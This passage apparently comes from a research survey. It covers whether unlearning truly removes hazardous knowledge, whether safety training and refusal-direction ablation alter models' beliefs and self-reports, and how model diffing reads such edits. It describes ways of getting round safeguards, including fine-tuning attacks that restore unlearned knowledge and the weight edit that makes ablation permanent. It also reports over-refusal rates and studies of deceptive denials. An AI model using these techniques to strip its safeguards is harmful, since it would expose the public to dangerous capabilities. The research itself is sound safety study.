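Deeb and Roger retrained on some of the forgotten facts and tested on others, so that retraining could not teach the answers being tested. They used five groups of 157 facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, chosen because knowing one is little help in guessing another. They unlearned all five groups from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, retrained it on four (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy well above chance on the fifth group had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

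They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, each adjusted so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5%. Their main measure was the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. With so few questions, each accuracy figure is uncertain by up to about 5.5 percentage points, which is too little to change the conclusion. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, retraining brought back much of the unlearned knowledge.

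The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these was still high with RMU, but below 35% with gradient difference and with training on incorrect answers. A rate that low is close to what complete removal would give, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. The researchers suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse than knowledge from pretraining. If so, unlearning studies that first teach a model invented facts will overstate how well their methods work on pretraining knowledge.

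Łucki and colleagues also found around the same time that a little fine-tuning could bring back supposedly unlearned knowledge. These results concern methods from 2024, and some newer ones resist relearning better. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method slowed relearning more than several older ones, but still fell short of retraining without the data. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that scored far better at forgetting than seven others when another language model judged the answers. But one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set partly reversed the forgetting, both for this method and for another recent one.

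Both papers used TOFU, a set of invented author biographies, for these tests, so Deeb and Roger's warning applies to them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), which includes a relearning test on news text, concludes that existing methods remain vulnerable and that a model's internal activations may keep information that no longer appears in its answers.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

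These methods may fail only because they imperfectly imitate a model that lacks the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) by making the imitation nearly perfect. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages. They trained a third model, starting from random weights, in the same way.

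Both students' outputs matched the oracle's very closely. But when the researchers fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster, while the student that had started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. Experiments with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern. The formerly bilingual model must have kept something in its weights that did not show in its outputs. This is strong evidence against any method that trains only a model's outputs and keeps its old weights, and matching outputs alone cannot prove that unlearning worked.

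A developer who already had an oracle would not need to unlearn anything, so the team distilled ordinary unlearned models instead. Each randomly initialised student learned the wanted behaviour from an unlearned model's outputs, without inheriting the weights that held the unwanted ability. The students resisted relearning much better than the models they copied, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. RMU left one arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, against 80% for another method, and its student resisted relearning less well.

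Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N,

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α (unrelated to the α in the unlearning losses) sets how much of the old model to replace. Higher values of α made relearning slower and the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

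Those figures come from small models trained for the purpose. On Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, UNDO also slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team attributes this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That explanation is plausible but untested at that scale. Developers often distil models anyway to make them cheaper to run, and unlearning beforehand would add little to their costs.

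### Leaving the text out of pretraining

Filtering the training data avoids having to find knowledge in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. In one version, they removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In another, for the last stage of training, they passed the documents flagged this way to a small classifier and removed only those it judged hazardous. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computation used for training. They observed no loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

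They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to turn its activations for harmful text away from their usual directions. It quickly stopped working even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

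The unfiltered model had limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50% on the biology part of WMDP, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. To account for this, they also tested on 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and on questions without options. The result is convincing for models of this size and knowledge, but a stronger model might work out more of the missing material from what remains.

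*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) offers some evidence against that worry. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from the training data, because a harmless document may contain a few unwanted sentences. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

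Both factors grew with model size. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, even though a model might seem to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise what to refuse.

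Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage. However, a person who has the passage already knows much of what the model would tell them, so the extra danger may be small.

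Many developers filter their data to some degree, but these filters don't necessarily remove dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves tailored detection of individual harms for later.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed

Filtering also depends on accurate labels, which are hard to get for billions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A higher threshold for flagging would spare more harmless text but miss more hazardous text. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to tolerate such mistakes. The developer trains the model on the hazardous text but confines what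 it learns from that text to a reserved part of the network, then deletes that part after training.

In the 2025 version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), training treats three kinds of text differently:

- For text labelled hazardous, the network calculates its usual adjustments, but the developer sets those for the ordinary weights to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
- For text labelled safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
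- Text without a clear label trains the whole network in the normal way.

The third group may still contain hazardous material. But once the reserved part has begun to specialise, this material mostly changes the reserved weights, even without masking. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of unwanted text unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model retained about as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, or 0.7% as many.

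They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general ability, it was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. It needed about 5–6% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general ability. Both models were tiny by current standards, and the tests measured how well they predicted text, so the results provide little direct evidence about dangerous abilities.

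*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. The module is active only for text on that subject and for a random share of general text, so that the rest of the model learns to work with or without it. The developer can then get several models from one training run by switching on different modules. For five combinations, this takes a fifth as much compute as training five models on filtered data.

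Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering by calculating the share of an ordinary model's training computation that would give the same result. On children's stories, a forgotten topic scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, while general performance scored 0.94 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering. In larger models, the gap on removed subjects widened while the loss elsewhere stayed small. Fine-tuning restored the removed subjects about as slowly as it did in filtered models. But that test used only about half a million tokens, about 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with much more data. Anyone releasing the weights would have to delete the restricted modules first, because a user could otherwise switch them back on.

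These methods work during pretraining, so they cannot help with a model that already exists. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move knowledge after pretraining in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. Further training on hazardous text changes only chosen experts and the routers that select them. Training on general text blocks those experts, and the paper argues that hazardous knowledge in the others then decays. This decay is doubtful, because Lee and colleagues' bilingual model relearned Korean quickly even after it had almost completely stopped expressing it.

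### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some developers try to make a safeguard hard to remove without deleting the harmful knowledge it blocks. Tampering attack resistance (TAR), for instance, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, while RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text. On an open-weight model, such a safeguard must also survive attacks that its designers did not simulate.

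Qi and another group of colleagues argued in 2024 that tests of durability can badly mislead. O'Brien and colleagues cite their critique for the finding that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and also damaged fluency and unrelated abilities. Small changes to an attack can greatly affect the result, so a safeguard may look durable only because the testers chose a poor learning rate or stopped too soon. Deeb and Roger saw this with RepNoise. After a more extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A fair test therefore needs new attacks designed for each protected model and a clear statement of what the attacker can do.

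In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals, and trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers afterwards. He simulates directional ablation during training and rewards the model for such answers in that state. Other parts of the loss preserve the refusals and ordinary answers of the unmodified model. In a harmless demonstration, a model trained to produce a marker phrase after ablation did so in 99.98% of answers, compared with 0.55% before ablation.

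Seven of the eight models he tested met his criteria. After an attack, 51–90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained errors that a judging model rated serious enough to make the procedure fail, which was 27–84 percentage points more than in unprotected models. The defence makes answers unreliable but doesn't remove the knowledge, so repeated sampling can still recover correct content, much more easily from some models than from others. The defence would also be useless if a copy of the model without it were public. The method creates a problem for researchers too, because a model that answers wrongly after ablation may still have the knowledge.

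### Deleted or not yet elicited

Failed elicitation cannot prove that an ability is gone. Deeb and Roger's test retrains a model on some of the unlearned facts and checks whether it can then answer questions about the others. If it can, the knowledge survived. Failure is weaker evidence, because unlearning could have hidden each fact in a different part of the network, in which case retraining on some might not bring back the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, which makes it hard to apply to a skill such as programming.

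Relearning speed can also be used to test whether a skill was removed, but Deeb and Roger object that a step count alone, say 300, doesn't show whether the ability was hidden or gone. The altered model has to be compared with one that never saw the data for that ability. If the altered model recovers the ability faster under the same fine-tuning, something useful probably remained in its weights. If both models learn at the same speed, the fine-tuning data can account for the whole recovery. Jain and colleagues used control models for the same purpose in their tests of hidden skills.

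Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment allows this comparison. They measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to match an ordinary model's performance on biology:

| How biology was removed | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
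| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, RMU mostly hid the knowledge, while SGTM removed it about as thoroughly as filtering. But the comparison has weaknesses. Filtered models still pick up some biology from other articles, so they only approximate a model that never saw any. A model may also relearn slowly because it is less capable overall. Shilov and colleagues checked this by stopping the training of filtered models early and comparing them with SGTM at the same level of general ability. In the later stages of fine-tuning, SGTM did about as well as the model trained without biology articles, so SGTM's small lead over that model in the table may reflect SGTM's lower general ability.

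A safeguard that obstructs fine-tuning could also make hidden knowledge look deleted. Testers can reduce this risk by trying several learning rates and using the fastest recovery as the result, as Lee and colleagues did. Even with these flaws, comparing the altered model with one that never saw the data is the best measure so far, because it separates what the altered model kept from what it learned during the test.

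The main obstacle is the expense of training the comparison model. A developer working with small models can manage this, but outsiders studying a large released model will rarely have a version that never saw the relevant text.

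## The case that safety training suppresses more than harmful answers

Some critics of safety training think it changes how a model answers harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, and that users may not notice some of these changes.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the easiest of these side effects to measure, because a tester only has to collect harmless requests and count the refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues recently found that Llama 3.1 refused about 10% of open WMDP questions. Those questions are close to dangerous subjects, so ordinary users should see fewer refusals, and a cautious developer might defend some of the refusals. Qwen3, a model of the same size, refused about a tenth as often, which suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

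A user who gets a refusal knows it and can rephrase the request or try another model. Users would be less likely to notice if safety training changed the content of a full answer. The main evidence that it does comes from two versions of one study by a group based mostly at Google. In March 2026, Kim, Street and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in three instruct models and asked the models about minds (*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*). In July, they added a second intervention and many more questions (*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*).

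Developers have reasons to stop a model from claiming to be conscious, since such claims can reinforce some users' delusions and lead others to trust the model too much. Kim and colleagues argue that the training that suppresses these claims also unintentionally makes models attribute less of a mind to animals and express less religious belief.

### Questions about minds

The models were the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers adapted a psychological questionnaire on anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human-like minds in other things. The models rated, for example, to what extent a cheetah experiences emotions or the ocean has consciousness, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). The July version has 21 items on technology, chatbots, animals, humans and natural objects such as mountains. Five more questions are about whether the model itself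 is conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it has a soul. The average of these five answers is the model's score for self-attributed mind.

Each model answered every item 100 times in each condition, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. For comparison, 500 US residents had answered the items on technology, animals, natural objects and chatbots in an online survey in May and June 2023. Their opinions of chatbots may be out of date.

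In the ablated condition, the researchers removed the refusal direction with the subtraction that Arditi and colleagues introduced. In the July version's other condition, consciousness steering, they added a vector instead. They took prompts and replies from a dataset that Chua and colleagues had released, in which each reply either affirms or denies that the model is conscious. They subtracted the mean activation for denials from the mean for affirmations and scaled the result to length 1, giving a vector v̂. While the model wrote its answers, they changed the residual stream x at one layer to

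x′ = x + c·v̂,

where c sets the strength of the push. For each model, Kim and colleagues considered only settings that raised its self-attribution score by 2 to 7 points, and limited the loss on MMLU to 4 percentage points. The steered models' claims to be conscious are therefore a product of the design, and the interesting result is what else changed.

### What ablation and steering changed

The July averages over the three models were:

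| Rated for mind | People | Unmodified models | Ablated | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | not asked | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Natural objects | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | not asked | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

Both interventions significantly raised every score except the one for humans. They also raised belief in the supernatural. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average over 13 items such as ghosts, astrology and telepathy rose from 1.20 to 1.63 with ablation and to 2.11 with steering. Steering raised the score for vampires from 0.84 to 2.12, where 2 means that they probably exist.

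Kim and colleagues also tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think or want. A typical question tells a story about office politics and asks whether one character wanted to help another. Ablation did not significantly change either theory-of-mind score, and average accuracy on MMLU stayed the same. Kim and colleagues make the same claim about steering in the main text, but their supplement records a significant fall of 6.8 percentage points, from 40.5%, on one of the two theory-of-mind tests. The evidence that social reasoning survives is therefore better for ablation than for steering.

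The effects go in the same direction in both versions of the study, but their sizes often differ. Ablation raised the models' rating of their own personhood by 1.16 points in March and by 2.74 in July. Belief in God rose by 2.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in March. In July it rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 6, equivalent to less than half a point on the March scale. Written reasoning before answering may explain part of the difference, because when Kim and colleagues left out that step in March, belief in God rose by only 0.43. In March, the unmodified models were also below the human average for all four kinds of non-human things, whereas in July they were clearly below it only for animals.

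### Do the answers become more human?

The title of the July version claims that inducing models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs. The questionnaire results support this for animals. Unmodified models scored 2.21 points below the human average, ablated models 0.66 below and steered models 1.29 above. For chatbots, technology and natural objects, the unmodified models' scores were already within 0.2 points of the human average. Ablation raised them to almost 2 points above that average, and steering raised them to more than 4 points above it.

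People also distinguish between kinds of things, rating animals 4.39 points higher than technology. The difference was 2.16 points for the unmodified models, 1.93 for the ablated models and 0.72 for the steered models. Steered models gave much the same rating to a television, a mountain, a cheetah and a human being. If steering pulls every answer towards 7, that could also explain why their rating of humans, which started at 7, barely changed. The same explanation doesn't work for ablation, because it left much larger differences between the categories.

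The better evidence that the altered models answer more like people comes from 95 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. When asked whether there is life after death, with −1 for no and +1 for yes, people averaged 0.61 and the unmodified models −0.73. Ablation raised the models' average to −0.07, and steering raised it to 0.53. Across all the questions, Kim and colleagues found that both methods moved the models' answers closer to the human ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human and model distributions fell by 0.314 with ablation and by 0.828 with steering.

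However, this measure heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to an answer many people choose. Suppose 60% of people answer yes and 40% no. A model that gives yes a probability of 0.99 has a divergence of

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.01) ≈ 1.18,

while a model that tosses a coin has one of about 0.02. The confident model agrees with the majority and still scores far worse. The researchers smoothed the distributions, which softens this effect. An intervention that only made a model less certain could still seem to make it more human. The answers on life after death show that more than this happened, since the average moved from the "no" side to the "yes" side, but the overall figures mix the two effects.

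### Three models with different results

The models behind these averages also differ widely. According to the July supplement, the unmodified Llama rated animals 6.23, close to the human average of 6.25, while the two Gemma models rated them about 3. The shortfall for animals therefore came almost entirely from the Gemma models. The unmodified Llama also rated chatbots, technology and natural objects well above the human averages.

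When asked whether they were conscious, the three models responded to ablation very differently:

| Model | Unmodified | Ablated | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.34 | 6.29 | 7.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.88 | 7.56 | 7.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.15 | 5.98 |

Most of the average rise after ablation comes from the smallest model. The larger Gemma still denied being conscious almost completely, even though ablation removed most of its refusals of harmful requests, so the refusal direction can't be the main control on the denial in that model. Kim and colleagues point out that the effects went in the same direction in all three models for nearly every outcome, but rises of 0.15 and 5.68 are too different in size to treat as the same finding.

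### The angle between safety and mind attribution

The researchers compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B to find out whether training had linked refusals to opinions about minds. They computed a safety direction from the difference between replies that refuse harmful requests and replies that comply with them, and a mind-attribution direction from replies that affirm or deny minds in other things. They then measured the angle between the two directions. At 90° the directions are unrelated, and at larger angles they partly oppose each other.

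Averaged over the model's 32 layers, the angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions was 100° in the base model and 110° in the instruct model. Its cosine went from about −0.17 to −0.34, so a step of length 1 towards attributing a mind also goes 0.34 backwards along the safety direction in the instruct model, twice as far as in the base model. The angle between safety and the consciousness vector widened from 94° to 100°, while the one between safety and theory of mind stayed at 86°. The March version reports a larger widening for mind attribution, from 97° to 122°, but only for the last layer.

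Kim and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning led the model to represent attributing a mind as if it were unsafe compliance. If so, ablation removes a component that pushes against mind attribution, which would explain why the ratings rise. In a placebo test, they asked about physical qualities of the same robots and animals, such as whether a robot is durable. The angle did not change significantly, so the subjects of the questions alone don't explain the result.

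The placebo also helps address the possibility that the result comes from wording. Refusals contain phrases like "I can't", and denials of mind contain phrases like "I don't think", so the safety and mind-attribution directions might oppose each other only because one points towards "no" and the other towards "yes". If wording were the whole explanation, questions about durability should have produced a similar shift. But the March version reports another control, on unrelated topics, whose cosine with the safety direction rose significantly, by 0.117. Instruction tuning evidently moves other directions relative to safety too, which makes the fall of 0.17 for mind attribution less remarkable.

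About half of the opposition between safety and mind attribution already existed in the base model, before any safety training. Even in the instruct model, most of the mind-attribution direction is perpendicular to the safety direction. The statistical test overstates how certain the result is, because it treats the 32 layers as independent observations although each layer builds on the one before. The comparison also covers only Llama, and ablation changed Llama's answers less than the smaller Gemma's.

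### From removing a direction to undoing safety training

Kim and colleagues treat the ablated model as a simulation of the same model without safety training. Their strongest argument for a hidden link is that they derived the ablated direction from requests that have nothing to do with minds. Of the 260 harmful requests they used to find it, 232 were about malicious use, and almost none treated the AI as having human qualities. Yet removing this direction changed the models' answers about cheetahs and the ocean.

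But these 260 requests are the researchers' own sample, not the data Meta and Google used for safety training. The developers may also have trained the models directly on denials of consciousness. In that case, the denials would be intended, and only the changed answers about animals and God would be side effects.

Ablation also removes only one component of the activations. It leaves everything else that fine-tuning changed, including the model's tendency to answer as an assistant, so it doesn't restore the weights to an earlier state. In Wollschläger and colleagues' tests, ablation made Gemma-2-9B, one of the models in this study, do worse on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. A model more likely to repeat misconceptions might well give higher scores to astrology and ghosts, even if safety training had never lowered those scores.

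A more general worry is that ablation makes models more agreeable. It turns "no, I can't help" into "yes, here is how", and a higher number on the mind questionnaire always means more agreement that something has a mind, so an agreeable model would score higher on every item. The researchers applied the placebo only to the angles, so it doesn't address this. They could have asked the ablated models how edible a mountain is, or to what extent a car is made of wool. If those ratings had also risen, agreeableness would be the better explanation.

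There is some evidence that ablation does more than make the models agreeable. After ablation, Gemma-2-9B rated technology 1.25 and animals 4.12, so it was not simply agreeing with everything. Some General Social Survey questions are worded pessimistically, such as whether the respondent hardly ever expects things to go their way, and the researchers scored these in reverse. Agreeableness alone should not make the answers to them more optimistic. In Llama, though, ablation raised the rating of animals by 0.40 and of humans by 0.36, which looks more like a small general rise than the removal of a bias against non-human minds.

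The researchers write that future research still has to test whether a model's claims about its own consciousness cause the other changes in its answers, and that such a test must control for safety objectives that might act independently. They are less cautious in their conclusion, which states that current safety methods "fundamentally restructure the model's worldview". The experiments show that two edits to an instruct model change its answers, but not what those answers would have been without safety training.

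### What the base model would add

Giving the questionnaire to the base models would directly test whether later training lowered the rating for animals and ablation brought it back. If the base models rated animals at about 5.6, as the ablated models did, that would support the claim. If they gave a rating of about 4, like the unmodified instruct models, the higher rating would have come from ablation itself. Kim and colleagues used the Llama base model to measure the angles, but they report no questionnaire answers from it.

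A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so testers would have to show it a few completed items first or compare the probabilities it gives to each number. Answers to questions about the model itself are also harder to interpret, because when a base model continues a text with "I", the word often refers to an imagined human author. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that such a statement isn't about the model and so isn't evidence about it. Questions about animals and mountains avoid this problem, so they would be the best place to start.

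Even if a base model and its instruct version differ, safety training may not be the cause, because the instruct model has also learned to follow instructions and speak as an assistant. The ideal control would be an instruct model trained on the same data without the safety examples. For a commercial model, probably only the developer has the data to train one.

Šekrst compared public intermediate versions of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, with between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, to trace how their statements about themselves changed during training. The usual formula for denying consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues for supervised fine-tuning. That stage made the models speak of themselves as AIs by default, and preference training then suppressed other claims about themselves. In these models, denial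 came largely from examples that somebody had chosen to include, and it can be explained without a link to refusing dangerous requests.

When Šekrst gave the tuned models their tasks without the chat template, most of the trained self-description disappeared and they behaved much more like base models, even though their weights had not changed. This fits the view that fine-tuning hides earlier behaviour without deleting it, although models this small may be a poor guide to larger ones.

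Some older evidence suggests that fine-tuning doesn't always suppress claims of consciousness. In 2023, Perez and colleagues found that both base and fine-tuned versions of 52-billion-parameter models agreed with the statement "I have phenomenal consciousness" 90–95% of the time. Developers have since trained many models to deny being conscious. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured such denials in 115 commercial models. A denial at the start of a conversation was the best predictor of a denial later, but models that had chosen to write about consciousness in between were less likely to deny it afterwards. According to the paper, this suggests that denial depends on context and isn't a stable property of the model.

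### Suppressing features linked to deception

If training teaches a model to deny something that it internally represents as true, the denial is a kind of lie. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) presents evidence suggesting that this happens. The researchers prompted seven commercial models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Six of the models described an experience in 66–100% of trials, compared with 0–2% after control prompts, one of which asked for ideas about consciousness. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, described one in every trial, but it also did so every time without any preparatory prompt.

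Berg and colleagues then examined Llama 3.3 70B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. People label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. The researchers picked features labelled as deception or roleplay, weakened or strengthened several of them together, and asked the model whether it was conscious. It answered yes in 96% of trials when they weakened the features and in 16% when they strengthened them.

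If the claims of experience were roleplay, one would expect the opposite, since strengthening roleplay should produce more of them. Berg and colleagues suggest that the models may be roleplaying their denials instead. They also report that weakening the features gave a higher TruthfulQA score than strengthening them (0.44 against 0.20) and had little systematic effect on answers about violence and other restricted topics. On that evidence, the features are related to truthfulness, and weakening them doesn't simply switch off safety training.

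But the effect appeared only after the self-referential prompt. With the control prompts, the model made no claims of experience whether the features were weakened or strengthened. If weakening them simply stopped the model from lying, we would expect at least some claims there too. The feature labels are also interpretations, so a feature labelled "deception" may respond to other things. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing a relaxed safety filter from a model's representation of itself will require access to base models.

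Weakening deception features and ablating the refusal direction both made models claim consciousness more often. But weakening deception features went with higher scores on TruthfulQA, while ablating the refusal direction has lowered them. The higher scores are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Kim and colleagues' work. An increase in consciousness claims therefore doesn't show whether a model has become more truthful.

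### Testing whether the denials are truthful

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked for a hidden "yes" more directly. They tested Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with between 0.6 and 120 billion parameters. They asked 51 general questions about consciousness, each in versions about the model itself, language models in general and humans. Each question also had a negated version, such as "Is it true that you are not conscious?" A model that agrees with everything would answer yes to both, so the negated versions provide a check for indiscriminate agreement that the mind questionnaire lacks.

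To test truthfulness, the researchers trained a classifier to read from a model's activations whether the model represents the true answer to a question as yes. The training questions had known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. For some of them, the researchers told the model to always answer yes or always answer no, so that the classifier would learn to distinguish what the model represents as true from what it is about to output. They also included questions that safety training could lead a model to answer untruthfully, such as whether it knows how to assemble a firearm.

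The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 for humans and 0.12 for itself. The classifier's figure for the model itself was 0.07, which gave no sign that the denials were untruthful. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the three figures were 0.96, 0.22 and 0.20. The classifier could detect other false denials. When Qwen3 denied knowing about subjects such as fraud and cybersecurity, which were not in the classifier's training data, the classifier put the probability of a true "yes" close to 1.

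Kaiser and Enderby also tried two other kinds of classifier, which gave less clear results. For some negated questions, these classifiers' readings contradicted the models' denials. But the readings matched the model's output when the researchers forced it to answer yes, so these classifiers seem to be poor detectors of what a model represents as true. The main finding therefore depends on one type of classifier, although it held across all three model families and with different training data.

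A self-referential prompt similar to Berg and colleagues' raised Llama 3.1's average "yes" for itself from 0.22 to 0.45. Kaiser and Enderby attribute the rises with this prompt mostly to a few questions, including whether the model can attend to its own mental states. The prompt also lowered Llama's average "yes" for humans from 0.96 to 0.62. It seems to have made the model less certain in general, so the higher figure for itself is less impressive.

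Safety training may still have changed the models' answers about themselves, despite these results. A denial is truthful here if it matches what the model internally represents as true, and training may have changed that too. Such a change would go deeper than control over the first few words of a reply. Running the classifier on base models could test this, if someone can get them to answer the questions.

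The two studies might also both be right. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the model had not been lying before, and that weakening its deception features may change what it represents as true about itself. They propose running the classifier while steering those features. If its reading rose along with the claims of consciousness, that would support their explanation. If it stayed low, the steered model's claims would be untruthful and its ordinary denials truthful.

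## The case that a change can be read from weights and activations

An outsider who has only the later version of a model could test it for months without trying a prompt that reveals what its developer changed. If the earlier version is also available, researchers can compare the two models to find what changed, which is called model diffing. They expect this to be faster because the difference between the models should be much simpler than either model.

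The main reason to think a change can be read from weights and activations comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning's changes should be limited in scope because it uses far less computation than pretraining. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare model diffing to the way programmers review only the altered lines of a program. They suggest that diffing could, hypothetically, have flagged the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 before OpenAI released it.

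Directional ablation can have a large effect even though it takes little computation. The difference it leaves in the weights is extremely simple, so it is a good case to start with.

### Comparing the weight files

The quickest test compares hashes, which are short strings that a standard program computes from a file's contents. Two weight files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes. If the hashes differ, something in the file changed, but a single altered digit or a new storage format is enough to change the hash.

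To find out where the change is and how large it is, an outsider can subtract each weight matrix (a rectangular table of weights) in the earlier version from its counterpart in the later one:

ΔW = W_later − W_earlier.

A common measure of the size of ΔW, the difference between the earlier and later weight matrices, is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing this norm by the norm of the earlier matrix makes layers comparable. Quantization should leave small differences almost everywhere, while an edit to one stored fact might change a few matrices and leave the others identical. Subtraction needs matrices of the same shape, so it doesn't work directly on a pruned model. The same problem complicates tests of lineage.

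The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, since a small edit in the right place can matter more than a large one elsewhere. The structure of ΔW can be more informative.

### The rank of a difference

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, meaning that nobody could build one of them by scaling and adding the others. To make directional ablation permanent, an editor replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

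W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW),

where r̂ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Take r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3).

- r̂ᵀW = (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) = (2, 3).
- r̂(r̂ᵀW) has the rows 0.6 × (2, 3) = (1.2, 1.8) and 0.8 × (2, 3) = (1.6, 2.4).
- Subtracting these from W gives W′ the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6).

Both rows of the difference are multiples of (2, 3), so its rank is one. The result is the same for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, where the rank could be as high as 4,096.

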